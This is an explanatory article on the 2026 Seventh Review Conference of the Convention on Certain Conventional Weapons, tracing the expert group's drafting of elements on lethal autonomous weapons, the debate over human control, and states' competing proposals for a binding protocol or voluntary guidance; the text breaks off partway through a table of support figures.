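# The 2026 Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the proposed rules on lethal autonomous weapons

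## The weapons convention, its expert group and the 2026 deadline

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons that strike civilians indiscriminately or cause soldiers needless suffering. The 128 states that have joined it normally hold a Review Conference every five years to examine the treaty and decide on new work. The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and dealt mainly with lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It ended before dawn on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (adopted text, quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). An expert group has until 2028 to do this, and states left open whether the instrument will be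 legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*).

### How the convention works

The main treaty covers joining, leaving and amending the convention, but bans no weapons itself. The rules on weapons are in five protocols, legally binding annexes that each deal with one kind of weapon. The latest dates from 2003. The table gives the number of states in each protocol as of July 2023, when the convention had 126 parties. The figures come from *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

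| Protocol | Year | Subject | States parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 119 |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Mines, booby-traps and similar devices | 106 (amended version) |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 115 |
| IV | 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | 109 |
| V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | 97 |

The numbers differ because states can choose which protocols to accept. Under Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins, and the rest are optional. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent. If one party to a war has not accepted a protocol, the parties that have accepted it must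 still follow it in dealing with one another. A state may withdraw on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year is up, it stays bound until the fighting ends.

So a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would not bind the United States or Russia unless they accepted it. A government that disliked the draft could let it pass and stay out. The history of Protocol IV suggests part of the reason a government might block it instead.

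### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Protocol IV, on blinding laser weapons, was the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used on the battlefield. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives an insider's account of its history. Louise Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the legal division at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and watches over the laws of war.

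Sweden and Switzerland first proposed declaring blinding lasers illegal in 1986, at an international Red Cross conference. The proposal failed, partly because most governments regarded the weapons as science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on how the lasers damaged eyes and how losing their sight affected people. By January 1995, at the last preparatory talks before the First Review Conference, 25 countries supported a protocol, while the United States alone opposed having one at all. The conference seemed likely to require consensus, so a few opponents could have blocked the protocol.

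Within months, the Chinese company Norinco marketed a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its power to injure an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre was close to production for the US Army. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the American position. States adopted the protocol on 13 October.

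The negotiators accepted narrow wording to reach consensus. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", a definition that negotiators based on the Pentagon's new policy. It does not cover range-finders that happen to blind someone. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The negotiators dropped the ban on production but kept a ban on transfers. The narrow rule still seems to have held, since the states parties noted in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) that there had been no confirmed use of blinding lasers.

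The protocol also had effects before it had legal force. When Doswald-Beck wrote in mid-1996, only one state had consented to it, but the Pentagon had already cancelled the rifle laser. Pressure from Congress came first, so the protocol was not the only cause. But a ban that other states adopt can make a weapon harder to buy, sell or defend in public, even for a government that never signs. A government that wants to keep such a weapon as an option therefore has some reason to block the ban rather than just decline to join it.

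### Consensus and the veto

Consensus means that a text is adopted if no state formally objects, so a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) says the rule "allows a single country to block a proposal" and blames a few countries for the lack of progress on autonomous weapons at that year's Sixth Review Conference.

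Article 8 of the convention says that states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", without using the word "consensus". The 1980 conference adopted the convention by consensus, according to a treaty history on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The blog Disarmament Insight pointed out in 2011 that the rules of procedure for that year's Review Conference did allow votes on some matters, such as overruling the president. In practice, objections affect much more than the text of protocols. In 2024, a Russian objection led the annual meeting of states parties to meet informally. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4* connects this with earlier Russian attempts to limit civil society's role.

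The consensus rule has a serious defence. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, briefed UN members in New York in 2025 (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). He stressed that the convention's parties include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack. He preferred to take longer and get "a future-proof consensus with everybody on board" than to settle for a quick fix that the militarily significant states would ignore. The laser protocol supports his case fairly well, since the one declared opponent changed its position within nine months. The argument loses much of its force when a state believes no new law is needed, because more time would not produce a text that state would accept.

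In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, each of the 193 members has one vote, important questions need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. But the Assembly's resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations, and even a large majority cannot make a military power join a treaty. Supporters of new rules have used both forums. Assembly resolution 79/62 set up the New York consultations that in den Bosch was addressing, and the Assembly voted on autonomous weapons again in October 2026, shortly before the Review Conference.

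### The law that already applies

States agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in the talks.

- **Distinction** requires those who fight to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack that would be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
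- **Precautions in attack** oblige those who plan or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

States disagree over whether existing law is enough. Russia and the United States, among others, argue that it is, Reuters (2026) reported in March. Other states want new rules to close what they regard as a gap in accountability, because international humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. Existing law is also difficult to apply in practice. Whether civilian harm would be "excessive" depends on the facts of a particular attack, and a weapon that selects its own target may strike some time after the last person able to judge those facts has looked at them. Even those who accept existing law may therefore not know what it requires of the officer who activates such a weapon.

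### From informal meetings to the 2023 mandate

In 2013 the states parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Review Conference of December 2016 then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (the expert group), which is open to all states parties and works by consensus. The conference gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017, but only the second of the two planned sessions took place.

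The group drew up ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, when the states parties endorsed the full set. The principles are general and non-binding. They affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The eleventh adds that the interaction between human and machine should ensure lawful use. In 2018 the group could only list options for what to do next: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of the human role and existing law, or no new legal measures. It met three times in 2021 but failed to agree on conclusions for the Sixth Review Conference, and its 2022 report listed much the same options.

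Outside pressure grew in October 2023, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to negotiate a legally binding instrument and finish by 2026. Both repeated the call afterwards. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the third day of the Review Conference, urged states to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control over when and how force is used.

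A month after the joint appeal, the states parties gave the expert group a new mandate, which set its task and deadline. They negotiated it without civil society present, as Reaching Critical Will complains in its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. The mandate required much less than Guterres and Spoljaric had called for. The group was to work by consensus, drafting "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" and considering other possible measures.

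In den Bosch called this a "carefully crafted formula". Elements are draft provisions, not a complete treaty text. An instrument can be any agreed international document, from a binding protocol to voluntary guidelines, and the last four words stopped the group from assuming either. States that wanted a treaty could therefore draft prohibitions with states that wanted none, without either side conceding anything by taking part. The mandate also required the group to take account of the existing protocols, which helped the states that wanted a treaty, and of "other options", which helped those that did not.

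The formula postponed the decision on whether the elements would be legally binding, and with it the decision to open treaty negotiations. In den Bosch told the New York meeting that a binding instrument went beyond the group's mandate. The postponement also meant that agreement on the elements could not show how much of them states would accept in a treaty, since a government may accept a sentence in a guideline that it would oppose in binding law.

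### Why 2026

Under its mandate, the group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference and was to finish "as soon as possible preferably before the end of 2025", according to the text reproduced in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of states parties. It had ten working days a year from 2024 to 2026, or thirty in total. No earlier mandate had run for three years.

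A Review Conference was the natural place to deliver the group's report because states parties consider proposals for additional protocols there, and the provisional agenda for November 2026 had one item for the report and another for such proposals. The treaty does not require new protocols to be adopted at a Review Conference, and an ordinary meeting of states parties adopted Protocol V in 2003. By 2025, however, the ordinary meetings were in difficulty. Three regional groups reported that September that they had no candidate to chair the next one, and Uganda's Arthur Kafeero agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last a single day with no general debate. On the usual five-year schedule, the Review Conference after 2026 would not take place until 2031.

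In the same March report, Reuters wrote that AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons had been used in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf, and quoted in den Bosch's warning that "we will be overtaken by technological developments". Because the report describes the weapons as semi-autonomous, their use does not show that any of them selected and struck a target without human intervention.

The expert group adopted its report, with a set of elements, on 4 September 2026, the last day of its last scheduled session. A United Nations transcript from the following week records congratulations to in den Bosch for consensus on elements "without prejudging its nature", so the question of legal force was still open when it reached the Review Conference, as it had been under the 2023 mandate.

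## The rules the expert group drafted, from rolling text to agreed elements

The elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 developed from a rolling text, a working draft of possible rules that in den Bosch revised repeatedly from 2024. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a good baseline for comparison. According to a note at its head, the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. States reopened much of the wording in their last week of talks. The adopted elements are weaker in most places, although the provision on legal reviews of new weapons seems stronger.

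### The five boxes of the December text

Box I sets out what counts as a LAWS. The drafters called it a characterization, which left states free to change it or to exclude certain types of system later. The characterization includes any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A system counts even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand or someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

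*Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, treats selection as the core of this definition. Selection distinguishes autonomous weapons from software that advises human commanders and from weapons that only deliver force to a target someone has already chosen. States argued for two years over whether "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage", and dropped the word for a time. Requiring all three functions narrows the category by excluding weapons that rely on a person to identify targets.

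Box II restates existing law and confirms that IHL applies to the development of LAWS as well as their use. Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants are still protected by custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

Boxes III to V contain the rules on prohibitions and human control, the weapon's life cycle, and accountability. The verb in each rule determines how much the rule requires.

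| Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Prohibited" (Box III) | Using LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with IHL; using LAWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires; attacking civilians or civilian objects with LAWS |
| "Shall refrain" (Box III) | Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, except the minimum needed for training and countermeasures |
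| "Must" (Boxes III and V) | Taking the rules into account in design, development and use; ensuring individual accountability; preventing and suppressing violations; investigating incidents |
| "Should" (Boxes III, IV and V) | Measures for human judgement and control; legal reviews of new and modified systems; realistic testing; training; reducing bias in data and people's tendency to over-trust machines; understandable interfaces |

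The prohibitions largely repeat what IHL already forbids. Most of the practical guidance, on how long a weapon may operate or how a crew should test it, uses "should", so a government could accept the text without following that guidance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, already obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons. Box IV uses "should" for legal reviews by all states, in addition to any legal obligations they already have.

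### What human judgement and control means

The central sentence of Box III is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of LAWS lawful. The text contains no definition of the phrase. Instead it lists five measures that states should take:

- keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics;
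- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the system in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
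- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), reports a clearer account that Pakistan offered in September 2025. In that account, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. Setting the area, duration and target features in advance also counts as control, so a person could satisfy the requirement largely before launch, without watching each strike. How well that works depends on how much the situation changes after launch.

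In the final session states argued over word order, with some wanting "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan, among others, objected that "human" would then no longer apply to "control", so a machine might exercise control by itself. Hankyoreh 21 attributes the loss of "human control" to the United States and others. Türkiye's statement on the last day refers to "control and human judgment", which suggests that the new order was adopted.

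### What the final session changed

In den Bosch issued a new rolling text on 5 June 2026 and included it in the draft report of 7 July (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1), according to his remarks of 31 August in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatically generated transcript. He circulated a revised draft on 3 September. The following evening he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of keeping the official date unchanged while talks continue, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The table compares five provisions at three stages of drafting.

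| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 draft report | Final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage | Weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" with the same three functions | Components "operating together", capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |
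| Ban on use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Included | Deleted |
| Detailed measures for human control | Five measures, all under "should" | "Human judgement and control"; no substantial change to targets or mission parameters without a human | "Control and human judgement"; some provision on mission parameters apparently kept |
| Limits on targets | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; use only against military objects | Still included a limit on the number of engagements | Limit on the number of engagements deleted |
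| Predictability and reliability | No separate clause | States should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a system works | Deleted |

Israel wanted to remove effects that cannot be anticipated from the ban, leaving only effects that cannot be limited. Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's effects. The United States called the ban redundant because another provision already required states to use LAWS lawfully. Austria replied that the ban had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law. Panama and Spain objected to deleting so many provisions so late.

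The Israeli and American arguments are hard to reconcile. The United States argued that the ban only repeated existing law, in which case deleting it would change nothing, but Israel opposed it for going further than the law does. Either way, the deletion removed a test designed for weapons that act out of their operator's sight and left the general rules to cover them.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph against making or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the group on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested that states could return to the paragraph in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

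**Predictability and reliability.** Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for learning systems, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended engagements. Hankyoreh 21 reports that a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for instance, would mean recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The definitions answered the complaint about clarity fairly directly, but the clause was still removed.

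Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability on 3 September, so that day's draft still contained them. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Belgium and Brazil gave similar warnings, but none of the three blocked the thinner report that followed.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other material that was cut, including references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The final report also refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole, which includes human rights law. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

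It is less clear whether the clause on mission parameters survived. Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the deletions, along with the review of modified systems. But in a statement made hours before adoption, Türkiye interprets a paragraph 36D on mission parameters. States most likely dropped the strict requirement for human approval and kept something milder. In the same statement, Türkiye counts the paragraph on legal reviews among those with "must", where the December text had "should". The new wording is nominally stronger, although in den Bosch had reworded the paragraph to allow for states' differing obligations.

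### The new characterization

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable" of performing the same three functions as before without an operator's intervention, and the engagement must be one that "results in loss of life". The legal scholar Aurel Sari reproduces and criticises this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

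"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated", which the United States had asked to reword. Sari doubts In den Bosch's claim that the meaning stayed the same. Under the older wording, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not belong, since the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third node may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording might make any sensor that could supply data for such an attack part of a LAWS, and it would then need a legal review. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

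The reference to loss of life was also new to the main sentence. On 31 August, South Korea proposed adding a reference to lethal force to meet other delegations' concerns, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Panama objected that lethality has no legal basis in IHL, which also protects civilians from injury and civilian objects from damage. Ireland and New Zealand worried that the change could upset a compromise.

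In den Bosch then limited the effect of the change. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, he recorded the understanding before adoption that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A system that can kill is therefore covered even when someone uses it in a way that kills nobody. Its design purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had declined to adopt proposals based on them.

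The hardest dispute concerned an exception that was missing from the December text. It excludes a weapon from the category of lethal autonomous weapons when people have already determined the specific target or group of targets, as with some fire-and-forget missiles. Ireland saw a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama and Nigeria supported this. Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets", fearing the second version would let a machine choose individual targets within a category.

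In den Bosch kept his word order and addressed Bangladesh's concern in the recorded understandings. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the exception does not apply.

### An illustrative example: two attacks on radar

Suppose an army has two ways to destroy enemy air defences. In the first, an officer launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The officer sets it to attack any air-defence radar in a defined area for two hours. In the second, a commander chooses one radar and fires a missile at it.

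The loitering munition is a LAWS because it determines which radar to hit, even though the officer chose the category, the area and the time. The munition counts even if the radar turns out to be unstaffed, since its warhead could kill a crew. The missile is not, because a person has determined the specific target.

A munition that can hunt for radars, but that a commander sends against one chosen radar, is harder to classify because its capability favours including it while the exception favours leaving it out. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, the United States classified such weapons by their use. A missile aimed at a tank that the operator had identified was semi-autonomous, but the same missile could be autonomous if left to loiter and find tanks. In den Bosch's instruction to read the provisions together does not clearly settle whether the radar-hunting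 munition is included.

IHL governs both attacks. For the loitering munition, the elements also call for control and human judgement, which the officer would have to exercise largely before launch. The officer would need to judge whether the munition can distinguish a military radar from one at a civilian airport, who is likely to be near the radars, and how much could change in two hours. If it cannot make that distinction in that area, the attack would be unlawful under either version of the text.

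The difference matters when the officer does not know what the munition will hit. Under the December text, a critic could cite an explicit ban on using LAWS whose effects cannot be anticipated. Under the September text, the critic would have to argue from the general rules on distinction and precautions, and the officer could reply that the available information had supported a reasonable assessment. The December text also advised states to limit the number of radars the munition could attack, but the final report does not.

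### The ICRC's two missing rules

In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) argued for keeping the existing elements and adding two rules to any future binding instrument. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature.

"By nature" is a narrow category that includes tanks and air-defence radars. A house becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, for example when fighters occupy it. A sensor may recognise the shape of a tank, but the status of a house depends on facts that can change within minutes. A person's status can also change quickly, since a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once. The December text went partway towards the second rule by saying that states "should"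 restrict LAWS to military objects, but this was only advice and did not require the objects to be military by nature.

Both radar attacks would be lawful under the ICRC's rules if they also complied with the rest of IHL. If the officer instead set the munition to attack any armed person in the area, the first rule would forbid the attack. The September elements contain no such ban, so the attack's legality would depend on whether the munition could distinguish fighters from everyone else and recognise surrender.

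States that consider existing IHL sufficient regard that as the right question. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered, with any weapon. In a 2020 statement, the United States asked whether concerns about autonomous weapons were about the type of weapon or about how people use it. If the problem is use, a ban on a whole type would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today, such as a strike on combatants far from any civilian.

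Despite that drawback, the ICRC's rules would be much easier to apply. A commander could tell in advance whether a mission was allowed, and an investigator could check afterwards without reconstructing what the commander had reason to expect. Existing law makes both judgments less certain, and the final report, without its clauses on traceability and anticipated effects, adds little help.

### Türkiye's reservations

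On 4 September, Türkiye read out a statement it had prepared for the adoption, a few hours early. It was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of a future instrument. It said that each "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to a state only as far as that state is already bound. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, not Article 36. It also denied that accepting the wording meant recognising settled customary law, which can bind states whatever treaties they have joined.

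Türkiye understood the text to set no standard for human control beyond existing IHL, and not to require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On its reading, a system could still act autonomously within mission parameters that a person had authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research or require states to share source code or training data.

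The statement also repeated Türkiye's position that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one. In den Bosch agreed to put it on the record. The day before, the United States had raised a related concern, asking that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. Negotiators of a treaty based on these paragraphs would therefore have to settle which of them go beyond existing law, and for which states.

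## What states proposed for the next stage, and why

The expert group's September report left the group's future to the Review Conference, which was to decide "by consensus" what work should follow. Of the three written proposals for a new mandate, two would have started negotiations on a sixth protocol, while the American one would have produced voluntary guidance.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
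|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Draft protocol | Annual meeting of states parties in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru | Draft protocol | Annual meeting in 2028 | 15 a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 a year |

### The three draft mandates

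Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven states had submitted their proposal by mid-October. Under the proposal, an expert group open to all states would meet three times in Geneva and deliver a draft protocol within the year. The proposal listed no prohibitions of its own, and negotiators were to build on the September elements. In a working paper of 13 November, the seven argued that states should settle the remaining disputes by negotiating rather than repeating the discussion. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun) describes that paper and the American one in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

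Several of the seven had made the same case in September, when a preparatory committee met to plan the conference. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the debate. Austria said that another mandate for discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Panama proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days at most if states merely repeated the old mandate.

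Human Rights Watch (2022) had listed the lack of deadlines among four reasons why the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty. A deadline leaves the veto in place, but opponents would have to reject a draft openly instead of letting talks run on. One year was still ambitious, since the expert group had spent 30 meeting days on its elements and the new negotiators would have had 25 to settle the remaining disputes.

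Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on LAWS, released his draft on 23 October, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Five days later he and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who was to preside over the conference, began closed consultations with other missions. Schialer seems to have wanted what Peru had called for in September, a mandate "bold enough" to allow real progress but balanced enough to attract the widest possible support. As a compromise, his draft gave negotiators a second year, but it still required a protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots kept calling for a one-year deadline and regarded any mandate for less than a protocol as a waste of resources.

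The United States' working paper, circulated on 4 November, proposed a five-year mandate. At ten days a year, this would give the group thirty days to write the first version, the same number Schialer allowed for a complete draft protocol. In September the American delegation had said that the group ran out of time on some subjects, including how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified systems. It had asked for specialist subgroups, voluntary exchanges about national practice and "more annual sessions". The November paper kept the same number of meeting days a year, so the extra time would have come from a longer mandate.

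### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

The United States said it preferred a voluntary text because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification and entry into force.

The point about revision has some merit. The convention's protocol on mines went unamended for sixteen years, a very long time for rules about software to stay unchanged. Norway and Switzerland suggested a possible solution in September. Both wanted a binding instrument but were open to combining it with guidelines or political commitments. States could then put the prohibitions in a protocol and keep technical advice, such as advice on testing, in a document that is easier to update.

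The American timetable weakens the argument that a voluntary text would be faster. The first version of that text would have come a year after Schialer's draft protocol and two years after the seven states' draft. Ratification could easily take that long, but a government that liked a draft could start following it before it was ratified, just as it could with a voluntary text.

More fundamentally, states disagree over whether any new law is needed. The United States argued in November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on LAWS. It has held a similar view since at least 2017, when its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions.

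Supporters of a treaty complain that existing law is too general for governments to determine which autonomous weapons are unacceptable, not that it fails to cover them. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC said that the September report recalled general principles without giving developers and users the specific guidance they need. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

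The American list of unfinished work gives this complaint some support. If government experts need several more years to explain how the existing rules apply, an officer in the field can hardly be sure of the answer now. This is a reason for more detailed rules, but not necessarily for a treaty, since voluntary guidance could be detailed too. A government could, however, drop voluntary guidance when it became inconvenient, and no other state could accuse it of breaking a treaty.

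A treaty's added benefit for enforcement may be limited. Verification was already an obstacle in the laser talks, and it would be harder still for autonomous weapons because, from the outside, a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one that a pilot steered. A protocol would depend mostly on each party's own laws and military training, and on complaints from other parties.

The United States also argues that autonomy can protect civilians. Its 2018 working paper, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, drew on existing military practice to make this argument, and the November paper repeated that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly. Russia made a similar claim in September. The claim is plausible for some weapons, since a munition that recognises its target more accurately may hit fewer bystanders.

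But this is an argument against banning autonomy itself, which none of the three mandates proposed. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, but its rules could still allow a precise anti-radar munition. The benefits of that munition are therefore no reason to permit weapons that target people. Evidence of harm is also hard to interpret. Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but the deaths alone are not enough to determine whether weapons under direct human control would have killed fewer people.

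### Would a protocol work without the major powers?

Singapore put this objection most clearly in September. It shared the hope for binding rules, but said that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of developing and operating LAWS did not join. Nihon Jiji Shimbun similarly argues that Japan would take on obligations while neighbouring countries' weapons remained unregulated.

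Under the convention, parties to a protocol must follow it in dealing with one another. This reduces the second worry, because Japan would not clearly have to observe the protocol's limits on use when fighting an enemy that had rejected them. It also reinforces the first, because the protocol would have the least effect in wars involving the United States or Russia if they did not join it.

The ICRC (2026) points to successful treaties on biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The laser protocol is weak evidence on this point because states adopted it after the United States had changed its mind. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions are closer parallels because the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Such treaties can also come under strain. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine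 treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never been bound by it.

Singapore is therefore probably right about how the major powers would fight, at least for some years. But the objection is less persuasive as a reason to have no protocol, because dozens of other governments buy, sell and use weapons, and a protocol could limit what they do. American and Russian support for a voluntary text would not guarantee much either. Russia said in September that each state should decide what form human control takes, and it could endorse general guidance while keeping that view.

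### Where other governments stood

Russia wanted the expert group to continue as "a forum for discussions" and opposed moving the subject anywhere else. India also asked for more deliberation, with time for states to compare how they were putting the agreed elements into practice. It warned against stigmatising new technologies and creating parallel sets of rules. Israel said it was ready to continue "constructive discussion" and stressed that the September report did not prejudge the nature of its elements. In its statement of 4 September, Türkiye explicitly opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

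In September, China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate acceptable to all, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. China (2022) had asked states to balance "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns", which is compatible with both binding and non-binding rules. Japan wanted rules that could achieve consensus. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it had favoured effective rules over legally binding ones, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

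In a working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), 44 states, including Pakistan, France and Germany, said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. They did not specify that the result had to be binding. France told the preparatory committee that the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany spoke of "a meaningful instrument" and also left its legal form open.

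In September, Britain asked for a mandate that would build on the group's results and preserve the consensus, but it did not call for negotiations. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, 50 states including France and Germany called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, and Britain did not join them.

The African Group, which speaks for the convention's African parties, supported a binding instrument in March. At the expert group's final session, it described the draft elements as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mainly developing countries, submitted a paper to the conference calling urgently for a binding instrument. India belongs to the movement, so the paper does not reliably show what each member wants. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but, like Russia, opposed moving the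 talks outside the convention. Opposition from a supporter of a treaty made the threat to negotiate elsewhere less credible, which weakened one form of pressure on the treaty's opponents.

### What the counts of supporters measure

Campaigners and journalists cited several figures for the level of support. They differ mainly because they answer different questions.

| Figure | What it measures | Must the instrument be binding? |
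|---|---|---|
| 130 states | General support expressed at any time since monitoring began, including by states outside the convention | Yes |
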